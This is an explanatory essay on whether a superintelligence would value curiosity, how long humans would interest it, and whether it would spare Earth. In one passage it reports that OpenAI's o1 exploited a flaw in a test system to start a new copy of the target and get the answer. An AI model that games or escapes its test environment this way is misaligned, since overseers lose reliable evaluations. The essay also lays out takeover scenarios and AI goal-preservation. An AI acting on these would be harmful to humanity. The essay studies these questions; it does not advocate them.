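Opinions differ on what to do instead. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) recommends having an AI learn human values in detail rather than writing down a simple substitute. Arbital discusses giving an AI limited tasks, or having it stop searching once it finds a plan that is good enough. Stopping at a good-enough plan might suit a curious agent fairly well. If its designers had shown it how to do science, and science already earned it enough reward, it might never look for the device.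 But the agent might also accept a small box of encrypted zeros as good enough, and a plan that is good enough for the agent could still be bad for everyone else.

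## Whether a superintelligence would have a curiosity drive at all

Anyone who predicts that a curious superintelligence would study people, ignore them or watch encrypted zeros is assuming that it wants curiosity reward for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares think it most likely won't. They still expect it to investigate the world very thoroughly, but as a means to other goals. An agent that learns only for that reason will stop when learning no longer helps it achieve them.

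### The case for a drive

Almost any goal is easier to reach if you understand how the world works. Schmidhuber argues that a short explanation of the past usually captures a regularity that also helps predict the future, so every intelligent system with goals should want to compress what it has observed. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about information in general. He expects agents with very different final goals to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as better reasoning, better technology and more resources, because these help with nearly any goal.

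This gives an agent a reason to want knowledge only when it is useful. Bostrom points out that learning takes time and storage, and that an agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge of its own. He mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain.

Schmidhuber's argument for building in the drive is stronger because it concerns how an agent starts learning. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for opening a lock, which requires 20 presses on ten buttons in the right order. Random pressing works about once in 10^20 attempts, so the agent will probably never get a reward to learn from. If it is also rewarded for discovering that certain buttons move parts of the lock, it can start learning right away. The agents without a curiosity reward in Burda and colleagues' maze failed for the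 same reason.

A commenter on *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, an earlier post by Soares, extends this argument to superintelligence. The commenter grants that a superintelligent mind could plan to explore without a curiosity drive, but asks how it would become superintelligent. Such a drive lets a system improve through free play instead of waiting for rewards from outside. On this view, powerful minds will have the drive by default unless developers work hard to leave it out.

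The competition among AIs that Schmidhuber predicts in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* might favor curiosity too, since an AI that explores might find an energy source that its rivals miss. But only useful discoveries will give it an advantage. Suppose one AI grows by 10% a year, while another of the same size spends a tenth of its resources on knowledge it never uses and grows by 9%. After 500 years, the first will be almost 100 times as large as the second. Curiosity for its own sake is an advantage only if AIs without it badly underestimate how often seemingly useless knowledge turns out to matter.

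### Working out what is worth knowing

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the choice between a mind that delights in discovery and one that never looks into anything. A mind can also estimate how much a piece of information is worth and get it if the price is low enough. Bostrom gives the standard definition:

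value of information = E[value of the best decision with the information] − E[value of the best decision without it]

where E means the expected value. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Say it has time to open one of two mines. Mine A certainly holds 100 tons of titanium, while mine B has a 20% chance of holding 300 tons and otherwise holds none. Without more information, the AI should open mine A, because mine B would yield only 60 tons on average. If it surveys mine B first, it will open B when the titanium is there and A when it isn't, which yields 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 100 = 140 tons on average. The survey is therefore worth 40 tons, and the AI will do it if it costs less than that. It doesn't have to enjoy geology.

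By this definition, information that can't change any decision is worth nothing, even if people will pay for it, as they did in the lottery run by Bennett, Bode and colleagues.

The calculation is harder when you can't foresee any use for the information. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an odd-looking patch of dirt. You have no reason to think it's important, but you dig out of curiosity and find buried treasure. They answer the objection that a machine without curiosity would have walked past by arguing that you can think of such cases only because you already have a sense that investigating odd things sometimes pays off. You also have a sense of which things to investigate. You would be very curious about a strange squawk from your bathroom, a little curious about a discolored patch of ground, and not at all curious about why your hand is still attached to your wrist in the morning.

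A machine could learn from the record of past discoveries when an oddity is worth investigating. If one odd patch in 500 has hidden something worth ten hours of work, checking a patch is worth 1.2 minutes on average, so the machine should check every patch that takes it one minute and skip those that take ten minutes. It could also correct these estimates much faster than evolution corrects instincts, which can misjudge which explanations are useful. People were long satisfied with the explanation that Thor throws lightning bolts when he is angry, and students today are often bored by the far more useful mathematics of lightning.

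Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about boredom. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat as much cheesecake as possible, weighted by how tasty it is, and that can judge a recipe only by trying it. It might spend its first million years using up one of its billion galaxies to try every plausible kind of cheesecake, never the same kind twice. Once it expects almost no further improvement, it turns all the other galaxies into the best kind it has found and eats that until the end of time.

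The exploring uses only a billionth of the AI's resources. If it makes the rest of the cheesecake 1% tastier, the gain is worth about 10 million galaxies of cheesecake, so exploring this much makes sense even for an AI with no desire for novelty. The AI knows that a person would find the rest of its life boring, but it doesn't care. It can stop exploring so early partly because nothing around it changes. An AI with rivals would have to keep learning, but only enough to deal with them.

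Soares's earlier post explains why these cases are easy to get wrong. People use "curiosity" for a kind of fun they value for its own sake, for the drive that evolution gave them, and for useful behavior such as noticing a surprise and working on it until they can explain it. An effective AI needs the behavior, but that doesn't show it will value the fun.

### How much the drive saves

Schmidhuber grants that universal learners, such as AIXI and the Gödel machine, would discover useful curiosity by themselves. He recommends building it in anyway because the proofs that these methods are optimal ignore constant slowdowns, so a method can count as optimal even if it is always slower than the best one by the same enormous factor. Schmidhuber (2003) says in *Gödel Machines* that this factor is typically far above 10^1000 for one well-known universal method. A robot that performs 10 trillion operations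 per second is too slow to rediscover curiosity that way.

Schmidhuber's argument supports a curiosity drive as a shortcut for agents that can't yet work out when exploring is worthwhile. A superintelligence would also have limited computing power, but it would be much better than today's robots at estimating what is worth knowing, so it would benefit less from the shortcut.

Even a fairly limited system may not need a curiosity drive. Gwern, an essayist who writes about AI, argues in a reply to Soares's post that curiosity is useful only under certain conditions. For example, an animal has to live long enough to benefit from what it learns. A kitten has to practice pouncing because it can't copy what an adult cat has learned, but a robot cat could start with a copy of a fully trained network and pool its experience with other robot cats.

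Such robots could even explore by being closed-minded. Each would commit to a different theory of the world and act on it until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the others would learn from the result. AIs can also learn from video of people doing reckless things like stunts, of which there must be hundreds of thousands of years. These alternatives to curiosity weaken the claim that powerful minds will be curious by default. Old recordings help least where nobody has been before, and a superintelligence would do much of its work there, but it could still send out robots with different theories.

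### Whether it would get rid of the drive

Even if training does give a superintelligence a curiosity drive, Yudkowsky and Soares think it might well replace the drive with a calculation, which would never distract it with useless puzzle games. They compare this to chess, where you will probably play better if you protect your pawns when that helps you win than if you are emotionally attached to them.

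The Gödel machine allows a more exact test of this step. It starts with one program for acting in the world and another that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms describing its hardware, its code, its environment and its utility function u, which is whatever it is trying to maximize. It can rewrite any part of its code, but only after it has proved that

u(rewrite the code now) > u(leave the code as it is)

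where leaving the code as it is includes going on to search for better rewrites. The same u appears on both sides, so the machine judges every rewrite by the goal it has now, even a rewrite that would change the goal. Schmidhuber says explicitly that it can replace its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

Whether the machine would drop its curiosity therefore depends on what u contains:

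| What u counts | What curiosity is to the machine | Would it drop curiosity? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curiosity reward only | Its whole goal | No |
| External reward only | A habit of its starting program | Yes, if it can prove that it would do better without it |
| Both added together | Part of its goal | No, though it may find better ways to satisfy it |

If u counts only curiosity reward, the replacement that Yudkowsky and Soares describe makes no sense. You can't calculate the value of information without a goal, and this machine's goal is curiosity reward. It could use the calculation to get more of that reward, but not to replace it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves argue that an AI that loves titanium cubes would refuse to turn itself into one that wants happiness, because it can foresee that there would be fewer cubes. A compression-progress maximizer would refuse to give up curiosity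 for the same reason.

If u counts only external reward, they are right. Schmidhuber describes a Gödel machine that starts running experiments because it has worked out that the results may bring it more reward, so it explores without any curiosity in its goal. Such a machine would have no reason to protect a curiosity bonus in its starting program. It might still keep a slightly wasteful one for a long time, because it has to ignore any improvement it can't prove with the time and memory it has.

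The last row is Schmidhuber's usual design for a curious robot. The machine protects whatever is in u, regardless of why the engineer put it there. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in a footnote, saying that the pressure toward efficiency applies to AIs that don't otherwise prefer to pursue knowledge in an emotional way.

A machine that keeps its curiosity reward could still stop doing science. Schmidhuber mentions dull environments in which a Gödel machine gets the most reward by repeating one action forever, as fast as possible. It may then delete most of its slower software, including the proof searcher. If a curious Gödel machine had a reliable supply of encrypted zeros, it might delete much of what it once used to study nature.

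Bostrom lists some situations in which an agent would change its final goals on purpose. For instance, other agents might refuse to deal with it unless they could see that it valued keeping its promises. Other AIs might be wary of a partner that would break an agreement in order to run an interesting experiment, so a curious AI might modify itself to put its promises first. But it would do this only if it expected the deals to bring it more of what it already wanted.

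Trained neural networks fit this picture less well, because training can change a network's goals even when the change doesn't serve its existing ones. A developer might reward exploration only as a means to something else and still produce a network that values exploration for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that language models may acquire some instrumental strategies as terminal values, as humans did. They call pure calculation the most likely outcome, but not a guaranteed one.

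They are more confident that AIs won't care about specifically human curiosity. That claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't count against the possibility that someone deliberately builds a machine to seek compression progress, which is at most a part of human curiosity.

### What this means for the forecasts

Schmidhuber's prediction that AIs will spread into space doesn't depend on curiosity. Bostrom argues that an extremely wide range of final goals would give a superintelligence without serious rivals a reason to gather as many resources as it can. Once it could build self-copying probes, a single one might be enough to colonize much of the observable universe. The goal could be as narrow as answering one question. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about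 prime numbers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

Schmidhuber's prediction that AIs will lose interest in us would come true sooner if their curiosity were only instrumental. They would stop studying us once we no longer mattered to their plans, even if they still didn't understand us. But that wouldn't make us safe, because in Bostrom's view even an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi would often have a reason to eliminate anything that might threaten it.

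Musk's plan depends most on a curiosity drive. An AI with instrumental curiosity would keep humans around to learn from them only as long as what it learned served another goal. Musk needs an AI that values understanding for its own sake. The Gödel machine suggests such a goal could last once it was in place, but a slightly wrong version would last just as well. Soares thinks even an AI with the right drive would have more efficient ways to satisfy it than keeping humans around.

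A machine has a reason to manufacture puzzles only if it wants curiosity reward for its own sake. For a machine that explores to find titanium, the key to a puzzle it made up is information with zero value. Yudkowsky's two objections therefore apply to different machines. A superintelligence with Schmidhuber's goal has a reason to make puzzles, while one with some other goal has no reason to be curious beyond what that goal requires.

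Bostrom thinks people could deliberately build a superintelligence that values scientific curiosity, but that we can't assume it would come to value curiosity just by becoming intelligent. The forecasts about curious machines therefore depend on either a developer who chooses that goal and knows how to instill it, or training that produces it by accident.

### What the systems of 2026 show

AI systems have recently made the kind of discovery we usually associate with very curious people. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. The model found better ones using algebraic number theory, which nobody had expected to help.

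On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

Nothing the companies have published shows that these results required a curiosity reward. OpenAI's account of the Erdős result doesn't mention one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model's abilities to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and OpenAI says in its safety overview that it improved how it grades the model during reinforcement learning. Alexander Wei, who worked on the company's 2025 model for the International Mathematical Olympiad, told Scientific American only that reinforcement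 learning in general means rewarding good behavior and penalizing bad behavior.

This is weak evidence, because companies say little about how they train their models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* reported that OpenAI had kept many details of the olympiad model secret. OpenAI has published a summary of the data it used for GPT-6 Astra, but a summary of the data doesn't show what the company rewarded. A company could also use one of the published bonuses for surprise without announcing it.

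According to The Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), Google DeepMind converted about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean and used reinforcement learning to train its mathematics system, AlphaProof, on them. When AlphaProof works on a hard problem, it invents millions of similar problems, tries to solve them, and learns from the attempts. The purpose is to solve the original problem, though the process looks a lot like play.

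People also supplied some of the curiosity behind these discoveries. OpenAI gave its model a collection of Erdős's problems, and the company writes that people still choose the problems that matter. On the Riemann hypothesis, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps. In a letter quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. So an AI can find deep and unexpected patterns while working on someone else's question. These results are much weaker evidence of how well it would choose its own questions, which is the role of curiosity in Schmidhuber's theory.

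Mathematics also offers unusually clear feedback, because a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything you can definitely test. Understanding AI says AI's ability may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding. If Yudkowsky is right, developers can probably do without curiosity reward wherever they can test results easily. Schmidhuber's case for the drive would then be strongest where tests are slow or rare, for example in predicting how a society will change over decades.

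Some language models do seem to have interests of their own. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview includes an assessment of the model's welfare. According to *Task Preferences*, an online summary of part of that report, Anthropic compared 3,600 artificial tasks in pairs to find out which ones the model preferred. For all the models tested, the best predictors were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. Mythos Preview's preferences had the strongest correlation with difficulty. It was also the first model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that involved more agency, meaning complex tasks with room to explore independently.

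*Model Welfare*, another summary of the report, adds that these preferences correlated with readings from probes for emotion representations inside the network. Anthropic remains deeply uncertain about what such findings mean for the model's welfare. Anthropic also reports that the later Claude Mythos 5 expressed a preference for more creative and narrative tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 did.

A model's preference for difficult tasks isn't evidence that it seeks compression progress, though it looks a little like curiosity. A task can be difficult because there is nothing in it to learn, as with predicting noise. A language model's weights also usually stay fixed while people use it, so it gains no lasting skill from the tasks it picks. It may prefer hard tasks because its developers trained it on many of them, or because its training data includes a lot of writing by people who admire a challenge.

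A better test would use a model that keeps learning and let it choose between tasks it can still get better at and equally hard tasks it can't. Researchers could then see whether it moves on once it has mastered a task. They could also require it to give up some of its ordinary reward for the chance to learn, much as the lottery players had to pay to see their cards early.

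## How long people would stay interesting, and what would follow

Suppose someone builds a superintelligence that wants compression progress for its own sake and looks for patterns in the world instead of manufacturing puzzles. People would probably fascinate it at first. How long that lasted would depend on what else it could study, and what happened to us afterwards would depend mostly on things other than its curiosity.

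### When a subject stops paying

Under Schmidhuber's formula, subjects compete for the agent's time. Suppose a machine can study only one subject at a time, and studying people would save it 100 billion bits in the first year, 50 billion in the second, and half as much each year after that. Studying the oceans under the ice of Jupiter's moons would save it a steady 20 billion bits a year. The machine should switch to the oceans after three years, because a fourth year of studying people would save only 12.5 billion bits. By then it has saved 175 billion bits by studying people and leaves another 25 billion unsaved. If the oceans offered 60 billion bits a year, it should switch after one year, having learned only half of what it could about people.

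This kind of boredom can be temporary. If the oceans later yielded fewer than 12.5 billion bits a year, people would be the better subject again, provided there were still people to study. A superintelligence could also study many things at once. If doubling its effort on the oceans brought less than twice the reward, it would do best to spread its effort across several subjects. It would then keep studying people as long as an hour spent on them brought more reward than an extra hour spent on anything else.

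All of this assumes that the machine knows how much each subject will yield, which it can't know before it has done the work.

### Predicting the next discovery

Herrmann and Schmidhuber try to solve this problem by defining a thing's interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from spending more effort on it. The older formula measures progress the agent has already made, but an agent choosing what to study next needs a forecast. They think their definition is also closer to what people usually mean, since we call something interesting when we suspect there is more to discover about it.

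In their setup, the agent combines the new data with its compressed record of everything it already knows and estimates how much it could compress the result. The new data may be noise, or they may contain a pattern of their own, like a repeating tune. They may also help explain older data, as the Rosetta Stone helped scholars read Egyptian inscriptions that had puzzled Europeans for centuries.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber then plot description length against computing effort. Imagine a recording of a piano piece that takes up 100 million bits in raw form. A minute of computing might reveal the repeated passages and shorten the description to 60 million bits. An hour might reveal which notes the pianist played and how a piano sounds, and shorten it to 2 million. Each reduction appears as a drop in the plot. If the next day of computing brings no further drop, should the agent carry on?

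To answer this, they switch to a related graph based on the two-part code, in which a description consists of rules plus whatever the rules leave out. The agent allows itself longer and longer rules, and a drop occurs when longer rules save more bits than they cost. Write *m* for the length of the rules at the last drop and *t* for the length the agent has now reached. The difference, *t* − *m*, is the stagnation length. The main result is that

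chance of another drop ≈ 2^−(t − m)

If the last drop came with 200 bits of rules and the agent has since gone up to 230 without finding another, the stagnation length is 30 and the chance is roughly one in a billion.

The formula comes from counting strings. Suppose the agent's best description is *k* bits long and *m* of those are rules. The remaining *k* − *m* bits could be anything, so about 2^(k−m) strings fit what the agent has seen and have no drops left. A string with a later drop needs at least *t* bits of rules, which leaves at most about *k* − *t* bits free, so there are only about 2^(k−t) of those. Dividing the second number by the first gives the formula.

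So the size and number of earlier drops hardly matter compared with how recent the last one was. Engineers usually do this differently. Kanitscheider and Gaven's systems, for example, use the size of the latest progress. Also, if another drop is coming, it is probably close, with about a 50% chance that it comes within the next bit of rules and a 99.9% chance that it comes within the next ten bits.

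The formula leaves out an error factor, which can be as large as some power of the length of the data. For data a million bits long, the factor could be a million or more. A stagnation length of 10 or 20 would therefore be very weak evidence that the agent has found everything it is going to find, while a length of several hundred would be strong evidence.

### What the agent believes about the world

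The forecast also depends on which strings the agent considers likely before it looks at any, which statisticians call its prior. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three, and you can picture each as a monkey at a keyboard:

- With the length prior, the monkey types the string itself. Short strings are likelier than long ones, and all strings of the same length are equally likely.
- With the algorithmic prior, the monkey types a program, and the string is whatever the program prints. This favors strings with short descriptions.
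- With the speed prior, the monkey types a time limit and then a program. This favors strings that short programs can print quickly.

Here is what each implies for an agent whose best description is 1,000 bits long and that has tried rules of up to 200 bits:

| Prior | Chance of another drop | Average saving if one comes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Halves with each bit of stagnation | 2 bits |
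| Algorithmic | Falls the same way, but is about 800 times as high | 400 bits |
| Speed | Practically zero | 400 bits |

Multiplying the chance by the saving gives the expected further progress, which is about 160,000 times as large for an agent with the algorithmic prior as for one with the length prior, although both have seen the same thing. An agent with the speed prior assumes that it would already have found any better description, so it gives up at once. *Position*, an earlier version of the paper (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026), calls the link between past and future progress "highly sensitive" to which objects the world contains. Two equally intelligent machines that started with different assumptions could therefore lose interest in us at very different times.

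### Tests on very small programs

The proof is awkward because it uses the busy beaver function to get from the length of the rules to computing time. This function gives the longest time that any program of a given length can run before it stops, and it grows faster than any function a program can compute. One more bit of stagnation can therefore correspond to more time than the universe has existed, and a real agent could spend a thousand years without a discovery while its stagnation, measured in bits, hardly increased.

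Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that most of these running times are physically impossible, so they also tested the idea with ordinary step counts. They used three simple systems that can each, in principle, compute anything a normal computer can:

| System | How it works | What they ran |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-tag systems | Removes the first two letters of a word and adds letters to the end, depending on the first letter removed | 120 million sets of rules, with up to 13 letters in total |
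| Rule 110 | Updates a ring of 512 cells, each according to its own state and its two neighbors' | 34 million starting patterns of up to 25 bits |
| Brainfuck | Runs a minimal programming language, here with seven instructions | 2.3 billion programs of up to 11 instructions |

Each program ran for up to 100,000 steps, and the researchers looked for strings that several programs had produced. If an 11-instruction program prints a string in 50 steps and a 9-instruction program prints the same string in 5,000, the string has a drop at step 5,000.

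In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last drop, the less progress remained on average. The algorithmic prior again predicted more remaining progress than the length prior. The speed prior predicted more than it did in theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly. So the trend doesn't depend on impossible running times. But a description of 11 instructions can't shrink many times, so these tests provide little evidence about things with many layers to discover.

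### From strings to people

Applying these results to humanity leaves out a great deal, because they are about a fixed string and whether more computing would reveal another pattern in it. That fits an archive of human history fairly well, but not living people, who keep adding to the string and may add something that couldn't have been predicted from the archive. A machine might therefore have good reason to think it had learned all it could from our libraries and still have a lot to learn from us.

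People also don't resemble strings typed by a monkey. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that living things, weather and climate may offer an almost endless supply of regularities, because each discovery reveals new puzzles. For such things, they expect a long record of progress to predict further progress better than the date of the last discovery does. They can't yet say exactly which prior would favor such things, so they can't calculate how fast interest in them should fade.

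A superintelligence could also consider what it is looking at, as well as its past progress. This has been compared to choosing a better prior. An agent that recognizes a mathematical proof might expect many more drops, while one that recognizes static might expect none. A machine that had already studied chimpanzees, whales and several societies of AIs would estimate how much was left to learn about people much better than the formula could.

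The graph also shows the best possible description for each amount of effort, which a real learner may not find. A long lull might mean only that the machine is looking for the wrong kind of pattern. Even so, a long lull gives a curious agent some reason to move on, though less if its subject has many layers, and we can't work out from this how many years people would stay interesting.

### Whether people could keep up

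The best argument that people would stay interesting is that they are complex, like the weather or a rainforest. Our genes, brains, friendships, languages and economies each follow patterns that you can't easily work out from the others, and some of those patterns change as we learn about them. For example, if an economist publishes a reliable way to predict share prices, it soon stops working.

Replacing us with artificial societies might also be harder than it seems. In *Position*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber warn that data a system generates for itself may be shallow, so the system learns something from it at first and then nothing more. This problem might apply to the simplified people in Alexander's *SimCity* example, though not to exact copies of us.

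On the other hand, much of what makes us complicated may be noise to a learner. The counting argument above shows that strings with a given set of patterns differ mainly in their leftover bits, which follow no pattern. Human lives could be similar. Suppose a machine knew everything general about people and still needed a million bits to record what each of us did on a given day. Eight billion people would add 8 quadrillion bits to its records every day, but the machine would get no curiosity reward from them, so it would find humanity boring despite our complexity.

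We would also compete for a superintelligence's interest with the many rival AIs Schmidhuber expects. If they thought a thousand times as fast as we do, a society of them might go through a thousand years' worth of history every year. A superintelligence could also simulate our much smaller minds far more easily than those of its peers, so it would probably run out of surprises from us sooner. In his Scientific American essay, Schmidhuber says that even people who upload their minds would have to change beyond recognition to compete.

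People would probably stop being a curious superintelligence's main subject soon after it had other superintelligences to study. It might keep a small part of its attention on us for much longer, but that might not be enough to keep us alive.

### While the interest lasts

A machine that finds us interesting doesn't necessarily need us alive, since it could earn reward for centuries from old records. Living people are useful to it only for the new data they provide. It would watch us or experiment on us depending on which taught it more, and experiments can hurt people even when the experimenter doesn't intend to.

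Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show how dangerous thorough exploration can be. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. They drop this assumption and consider agents that are asymptotically optimal. In any world that a computer could simulate, such an agent is guaranteed to eventually do about as well as anyone could from its current position.

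They prove that these agents must try everything, over and over. Suppose an agent gives up on some course of action after a hundred attempts. In some possible world that has looked exactly like the real one so far, attempt 101 would bring the maximum reward forever. An agent whose guarantee covers every possible world can't ignore that one, so it has to try again. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He knew better than to test it, but it bothered him that he would never know.

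If something dangerous remains possible, an agent that keeps trying everything will eventually do it. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of getting through 10,000 attempts safely is about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, any given event will either happen or move permanently out of the agent's reach. The agent will therefore either destroy itself or lose the ability to, which for a capable agent in the real world would mean losing most of its abilities. The proof assumes that no course of action in the real world brings almost maximal reward forever, but the best-known agents of this type behave the same way even without that assumption. Two of them explore by seeking information, much like the knowledge-seeking agent that Hutter helped design.

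The theorem covers not just the agent's own destruction but any event that its observations would reveal, including the death of everyone on Earth. An agent that insisted on trying everything would eventually kill us all unless it lost the power to do so first.

A compression-progress maximizer wouldn't have to be this reckless, because it would weigh what it might learn against what it might lose. AIXI does this, and Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example of how such an agent can stop exploring. One button always gives half a point. Another gives nothing until some unknown moment and one point every time after that, but there is a 50% chance that this moment never comes. At the start, trying the second button once is worth 0.59 on average, compared with 0.50 for staying with the first. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the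 agent never tries it again.

A compression-progress maximizer has a strong reason to avoid experiments that might destroy it, since its destruction would end its rewards. It has a much weaker reason to avoid experiments that might destroy us. It would lose only the patterns it still expected to find in us, so an experiment that taught it more than that would be worth running.

Cohen and colleagues propose a safer agent, called Mentee, that explores only by handing control to a mentor, who could be a person. It does this more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help. In a simple simulated world with a weak mentor, it did better than the mentor and the agents that try everything.

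With a good mentor, a curious machine of this kind would probably not run experiments that a decent scientist would refuse to run. But the mentor limits only how the machine explores. Once it stopped asking for help, it would do whatever earned it the most reward according to what it had learned.

### Why the ants are still here

Schmidhuber is reassuring about what happens after machines lose interest in people, partly because of what has happened to ants. He told BCG that ants have survived alongside humans and that all ants together still weigh about as much as all humans.

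The weight is probably too high, though not absurdly so. *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) discusses a careful estimate of 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for every person. Their bodies contain 12.3 million tons of carbon, about a fifth as much as human bodies do. Earlier estimates ranged from 5 to 100 million tons, and Fayle and Klimes expect the new figure to rise as more data come in. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) gives a dry weight of about 20 million tons for ants in the soil. Roughly half of dry biomass is carbon, so the two estimates agree fairly well.

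Ants are doing well overall, and Schmidhuber is right that a smarter species doesn't automatically wipe out a simpler one. But indifference is only part of why we spare ants. We also need living soil and forests ourselves, and we couldn't get rid of every ant if we tried. Ants do worse where we want the land for something else. Fayle and Klimes note that plantations generally have fewer ants than forests, and that people have altered 55% of the world's ice-free land habitats. Machines that don't eat or breathe wouldn't need soil and forests as we do, and people are much easier to find than ants.

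Less adaptable insects have done worse. *Hylaeus navai* lives high in the trees of Fiji and belongs to a group of bees that scientists discovered only recently. *Genomics Reveal Population Crash and Range Contraction in Elusive Fijian Hylaeus Bees* uses the bees' DNA to estimate that the species' effective population size, a measure based on genetic diversity, has fallen by about 99% since Europeans colonized the islands. The timing doesn't prove that people caused the decline, but if they did, they did so without knowing the bee existed.

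### Whether we could trade

Grace (2023) argues in *We don’t trade with ants* that we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want. They could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning pipes or finding leaks. She estimates that a million of them could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, probably less than a human cleaner would charge. But we can't even offer them a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the house. People often cite ants as a reason a superintelligence wouldn't trade with us, but an AI could talk to us. It could at least ask us to move out of the way, which might be easier than killing us.

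This weakens the comparison with ants, but it doesn't show that trade would keep us alive. Grace accepts that AIs will probably at some point do everything we can do. In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Yudkowsky adds that a buyer who wants what you are selling will still refuse your price if someone else sells it for less.

Economists have a well-known reply, comparative advantage, which Yudkowsky explains with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country still ends up with 30 of both, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both work less,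 even though Freedonia is better at making both goods.

But the calculation assumes that Sylvania will go on existing whatever happens, and leaves out the possibility that Freedonia would gain more by taking Sylvania's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many weren't worth what it cost to feed them. Similarly, a superintelligence would gain from keeping us only if our work were worth more to it than whatever it could do with our land and sunlight.

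### How little sunlight we need

Schmidhuber's other reason for calm is that space has far more to offer than Earth. Yudkowsky argues that this wouldn't protect us, because machines would need a reason to spare Earth even if they gave up very little by doing so. He imagines machines that surround the Sun with solar collectors, and puts Earth's share of the Sun's light at 4.5 parts in 10 billion. If the machines left a gap for Earth, they would lose that fraction of the light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he is rich.

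Going into space also wouldn't take the machines very far from us at first. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. It is eight light-minutes away, while the next star is more than four light-years away. The Sun is therefore the richest resource in our part of space, and life on Earth can't do without it.

Yudkowsky doubts that the machines would be satisfied with less, because companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and training an AI to do this also trains it to be persistent. In 2024, for example, OpenAI gave its model o1 a hacking exercise in which the target computer had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, used it to start a new copy of the target, and got the answer that way. Yudkowsky adds that a lazy AI might build a hardworking one to serve it. The argument is simpler for a compression-progress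 maximizer, because its reward has no upper limit and more energy lets it collect and compress more data.

The most hopeful reply is that sparing Earth would take so little of an AI's resources that it would need to care about us only very slightly. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that wanted to keep us alive could easily do so. At 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies run on 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. His essay is a response to people who think the size of the solar system alone would keep us safe. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, agrees that superintelligences that didn't care about us wouldn't spare the sunlight. The disagreement is about whether they would care a little.

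That little would have to be about us in particular. If Arnault gave $77 each to randomly chosen causes, he would run out of money after about 2 billion, and there are far more possible causes than that.

A curious machine might have a reason to spare people even after it had mostly lost interest in them, because they might still teach it something. If its reward rises in proportion to the energy it uses, Earth would need to provide only one part in 2 billion of the machine's total reward to be worth the sunlight it receives. If the machine were running out of things to discover, that last bit of sunlight would add even less reward, so even slightly interesting people would be worth sparing. But if it could keep turning extra energy into reward at the same rate, as it could by manufacturing puzzles, people would have to be at least as rewarding per watt as the puzzles.

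But a superintelligent agent could also keep a few thousand people in a habitat and use the rest of our sunlight for its own purposes. If those people taught it nearly as much as eight billion would, its curiosity would give it little reason to keep the rest of us.
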